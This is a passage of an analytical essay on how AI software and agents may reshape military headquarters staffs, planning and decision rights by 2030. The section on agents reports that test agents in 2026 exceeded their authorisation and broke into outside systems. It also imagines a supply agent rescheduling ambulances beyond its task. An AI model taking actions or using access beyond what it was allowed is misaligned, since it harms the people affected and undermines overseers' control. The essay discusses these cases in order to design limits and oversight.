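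Those containers matter because an enemy will jam communications. If the division's software runs in a data centre 2,000 kilometres away, the staff loses it when the link fails, quite possibly as the enemy attacks. A computer at the headquarters avoids this but usually has to run a smaller model on whatever data arrived before the jamming began. The Army planned to test NGC2 under electronic warfare and cyberattacks in Colorado in May 2026. It is also adding satellite, ground and private 5G links so that one can replace another. More links make a complete failure less likely, but each one emits signals that an enemy can detect.

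People may be slower to change than the equipment. Colonel Arnel David, who runs NATO's Maven task force, told Forces News that generals and admirals support the system, while a "frozen middle" of officers of his own rank would rather stay with PowerPoint. Some of that is probably habit, but these officers also check the details of a plan and answer for its mistakes. A colonel could have good reasons for going slowly after an exercise like the one in which Donovan's plan ignored its resource limits. A headquarters can find out whether these officers have such reasons by asking which errors they have seen.

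Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that the technology is less of an obstacle than budgets, competition with existing programmes and a bureaucracy that smaller software companies struggle to get through. Together, these limits suggest that most headquarters in 2030 will use models from 2028 or 2029 with procedures from several years earlier.

### The case for a smaller staff

Armies still divide a staff much as Napoleon's army did. NATO numbers the sections from 1 to 9. Section 1 handles personnel, 2 intelligence, 3 operations and 4 supply, while 9 deals with civilian agencies and foreign partners. Headquarters have added people as they took on aircraft, satellites and computer networks. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, argue that this structure is now too slow and that a few officers with AI agents should replace it.

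In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025), Benjamin Jensen, an Army reserve officer, gives practical reasons for smaller headquarters. Large staffs spend much of their time on internal coordination. They also need large command posts, which give off radio signals and can be destroyed by missiles and drones, as has happened to Russian headquarters in Ukraine. That danger is a good reason to shrink command posts even if the AI proves disappointing.

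Jensen and Strohmeyer compare three designs. For the division defending its river, a *networked* staff would keep the usual sections but give each a small team and an agent. The intelligence agent would send its estimate of the enemy's crossing site straight to the artillery agent, which would check the ammunition and propose targets for officers to review. The design would work badly if the link between those agents broke.

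A *relational* staff would turn the sections into groups of agents, with each group writing a whole plan. One group might plan to hold the river line while another planned to strike the enemy's bridging vehicles first, and the commander would choose between them. This arrangement would need the fewest people, but a commander with little experience might not know what to ask the agents for.

In an *adaptive* staff, a few officers would work with a planning agent, and other agents would keep adjusting the plan as supplies, readiness and enemy movements changed. The plan would never be quite final, and the commander would guide it as it changed.

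The study's evidence for the adaptive design is thin. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude more than 200 texts and asked how each staff would cope with a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and a landing. All three models' answers favored the adaptive staff. Officers then discussed the results in three workshops of about ten people each. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative. The models had helped to devise the designs and list their strengths and weaknesses, so they were partly evaluating their own work. They were also trained on much the same text, so their agreement may come from a shared error.

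The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose Donovan platform the researchers used. The conclusion may still be right, but researchers with no commercial interest in it should repeat the comparison with real staffs.

### The case against

Wilcox and Metcalf think the software is not good enough to justify reorganising a staff around it. In experiments at the Army War College, language models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember a long operation. An agent would have to do many such tasks in a row without supervision. This objection has weakened because models have improved and an agent can hand the calculation to another program.

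Their argument about ownership doesn't depend on how good the model is. A good staff officer treats the commander's problem as their own because they will have to brief the plan and soldiers will live with the result. A commander also knows things about the units that nobody enters in a database, such as which battalion is exhausted. If agents write the plan and six officers approve it, perhaps none of them will understand it well enough to change it under fire. Jensen and Strohmeyer concede a version of this when they cite the military saying that plans are worthless but planning is priceless.

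The two sides also disagree about how much work a staff should be able to do without its software. Suppose software lets 20 officers do the work of 60. If jamming cuts it off for six hours, the 20 can do only 120 of the 360 hours of work the division needs. Stationing the other 40 further back protects them from rockets, but jamming would cut them off as well. The smallest safe staff at the front is therefore the number of officers who can keep the division fighting with radios and paper maps. Armies could find that number by switching the software off in exercises. It would probably be well below the number in today's headquarters but well above the number in the boldest proposals.

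### Who decides when everyone sees the same map

Shared data changes which commanders can make a decision. When only a brigade knows that a ridge is empty and the enemy's observers are in a village, its commander decides what to do. In 2030 the division commander may be watching the same village on live video and could order a single company into it. But the brigade will also be able to see the neighbouring brigade's position and the division's stock of rockets, so it could act sensibly with less guidance.

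Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose deliberately giving people unequal information. Detailed data would go up to higher headquarters, where AI would condense it, and each unit would get back only what it needs for its task. They cite research in which more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They also acknowledge that live data can tempt senior leaders to micromanage every tactical decision.

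In one example, a Ukrainian intelligence officer sees a suspected armoured column on a filtered display and requests a strike without needing the full video or the reports behind it. This is quick and spares the officer from sorting through large amounts of data. But the officer can't check whether the column has been labelled correctly, so whoever sets the filter makes part of the decision.

Software permissions partly determine who has authority. If only the division can release rockets, a brigade with perfect data still has to ask the division. A general's incentives probably matter more. A general who can watch a battalion being lost, and who will have to explain the loss, will find it hard not to interfere with the battalion commander's decisions. But a division commander doesn't have time to supervise every battalion this closely, since spending ten minutes an hour on each of nine battalions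 would take 90 minutes.

One workable rule is for the division to make the decisions that affect everybody, such as when to commit the reserve, where to fire the division's rockets and whether to do anything that could widen the war, because it can see the competing needs. The choice of which side of a village to attack from affects one brigade, whose officers know more about it than the division can see on video. Jamming strengthens the case for leaving such choices to the brigade. Subordinates who have spent six months asking for permission will probably wait for an answer when jamming cuts the radio, and an army can't restore the habit of acting alone that quickly.

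### Where the saved hours go

Jensen expects officers to use the time they save on slides and routine estimates to ask "what if" questions. The Army's leaders instead emphasize striking faster. In the announcement that NGC2 was ready to expand, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that the side that can find a target, process the data and strike fastest wins. The Army also lists attacking more targets in less time among the system's benefits.

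If software saves the division six of its 24 planning hours, the staff could war-game two more courses of action, send the order early to give the brigades 54 hours instead of 48, or start planning another operation. The last choice is the most tempting for a commander under pressure, because a second operation is easier to see than an avoided mistake.

Targeting in the war with Iran suggests that headquarters face pressure to use faster software to do more. Stanley said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. This shows that a headquarters can take on much more work with faster software, but it doesn't prove that anyone thought less about each target, since the total includes no review times.

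The best use of the time saved depends on the enemy's timetable. If an enemy bridging vehicle may leave in ten minutes, speed matters a lot. If the enemy needs two days to move its reserves, issuing an order six hours sooner may help the division very little, and another war game might help more. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless commanders also change who decides and who checks.

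A headquarters could follow the model of the one-third rule for planning time and, before the operation begins, set aside half of any hours saved for testing the plan. A commander could override this rule in an emergency, but would have to do so openly.

### How officers would still learn

Much staff work is dull, but officers learn from it. A captain who works out a brigade's fuel by hand discovers which figures units exaggerate and how far a convoy really travels at night. Playing the enemy in a war game teaches the captain how a plan looks to an opponent. Fifteen years later, the captain, now a colonel, glances at a timetable and senses that it's too optimistic. If software does the fuel estimate and plays the enemy, the captain will approve more plans but make fewer of the mistakes that build that judgement.

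Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing mental work to a tool. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list it among the risks of military decision support, but the best measurements come from other professions. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined experienced specialists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent in the months afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

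Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints written by teachers instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and most of the harm in the exam disappeared.

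Neither study tested officers, and spotting growths on a screen or taking a school exam is not much like planning a campaign. But the studies suggest that a tool's design matters as much as whether people use it. Planning software for junior officers could ask for their fuel estimate before showing its own, then point out any convoy they left out. This takes longer, so it suits a staff college or an exercise better than a war.

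Jensen wants officers to learn how agents work, including how to build them. That is useful, but it doesn't replace knowing how long a division takes to cross a river. Armies would also discover the damage late. A captain of 2027 is unlikely to command a brigade before about 2040, so a headquarters could look competent in 2030 because its colonels learned their trade before the software arrived. One early sign would be a widening gap between staffs' performance in exercises with and without the software.

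### Agents in staff work

In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025) expect agents, working alone or together, to speed up the disruption that AI is already causing in planning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are more sceptical and advise against using one huge language-model agent for everything.

In 2026 leading AI developers reported several cases in which agents under test went beyond what people had authorised, and some broke into outside organisations' systems. In some cases people had set up the test environment wrongly, so agents that should have been isolated could reach the internet. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills, which made break-ins much more likely than they would be in an office. Even so, a headquarters cannot rely on an instruction or an unchecked barrier to keep an agent within set limits.

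The division might tell an agent to get 40 lorries of ammunition to a rocket battery by dawn. The agent finds that a bridge on the route is reserved for ambulances from two until four. A human supply officer would almost certainly ask before changing that, but an agent with permission to edit the bridge timetable may reschedule the ambulances because its task didn't mention them.

Mission command works with human officers because they share the commander's training and know many limits that nobody wrote down. An AI agent lacks that background, so it needs the detailed orders that good commanders try not to give people, and other software has to enforce them. For example, an agent scheduling supply lorries across a bridge overnight could be allowed to read every timetable, change only the lorries' timetable, and message the bridge's traffic officer about anything else. Its permission should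 expire at dawn, and an officer should be able to stop it without its cooperation.

If an agent exceeds its authority in one task out of 1,000, a headquarters that gives its agents 500 tasks a day should expect a lapse every two days on average. Most would be trivial. The staff can keep the consequences small by limiting agents to tasks whose results can be reversed, such as writing a draft, running a query or making a booking, and by keeping them away from anything that fires a weapon or moves troops towards a border.

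### Three headquarters in 2030

These choices could produce quite different headquarters from the same software.

| | Drafting aid | Recommender | Agents within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work of the software | Summarises reports and drafts orders | Ranks targets, supply plans and courses of action | Carries out tasks without approval of each step |
| Observable signs | Staff about as large as today; exercises continue during outages | Certified users; records of approval times and rejections | Written permissions with expiry dates; fewer junior posts; staff who monitor agents |
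| Main risk | A summary leaves out the fact that mattered | Approval becomes a formality | A permitted step does serious harm before anyone notices |

In the first headquarters, the division's planners still develop and war-game the two crossings themselves. A language model turns their notes into an order and shortens 200 pages of reports to five. This is mostly harmless, but if the summary drops a patrol's remark that the river is rising, the whole staff will plan around an outdated water level. Planners can guard against this by reading the original reports on the few assumptions that would ruin the plan if they were wrong.

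The second headquarters receives ranked crossings and target lists, and an officer accepts or rejects each one. American targeting already works roughly like this. An inspector could judge whether the officers are still making decisions by measuring how long they spend on each recommendation and what share of planted errors they catch. Counting approvals would help very little.

In the third scenario, an officer sets limits in the morning, and agents reroute convoys, request repairs and update the brigades' maps all day. Fewer people work at the command post, which makes it harder to find and destroy. The staff learns of many decisions only afterwards, so a mistake in the limits can do damage all day. The agent that moved the ambulances followed its rules, and that kind of failure is more likely than an agent breaking them.

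In 2030, a headquarters in a well-funded army will most probably rely on AI more for some tasks than for others. Software recommendations are already normal in targeting and should spread to supply as the data improve. Agents will probably begin with administrative tasks, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Campaign planning has the least feedback and the most at stake, so software may still be mainly a drafting aid there. Poorer armies, and units whose NGC2 equipment is late, may have little more than a chatbot and a shared map.

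A headquarters can also change from one kind to another without any commander choosing it. Suppose officers approve 998 of every 1,000 supply recommendations, spending four seconds on each. The software is officially a recommender with human approval, but in practice it is already acting alone. Because everybody believes that a person is checking, nobody has written the limits that an agent would need.
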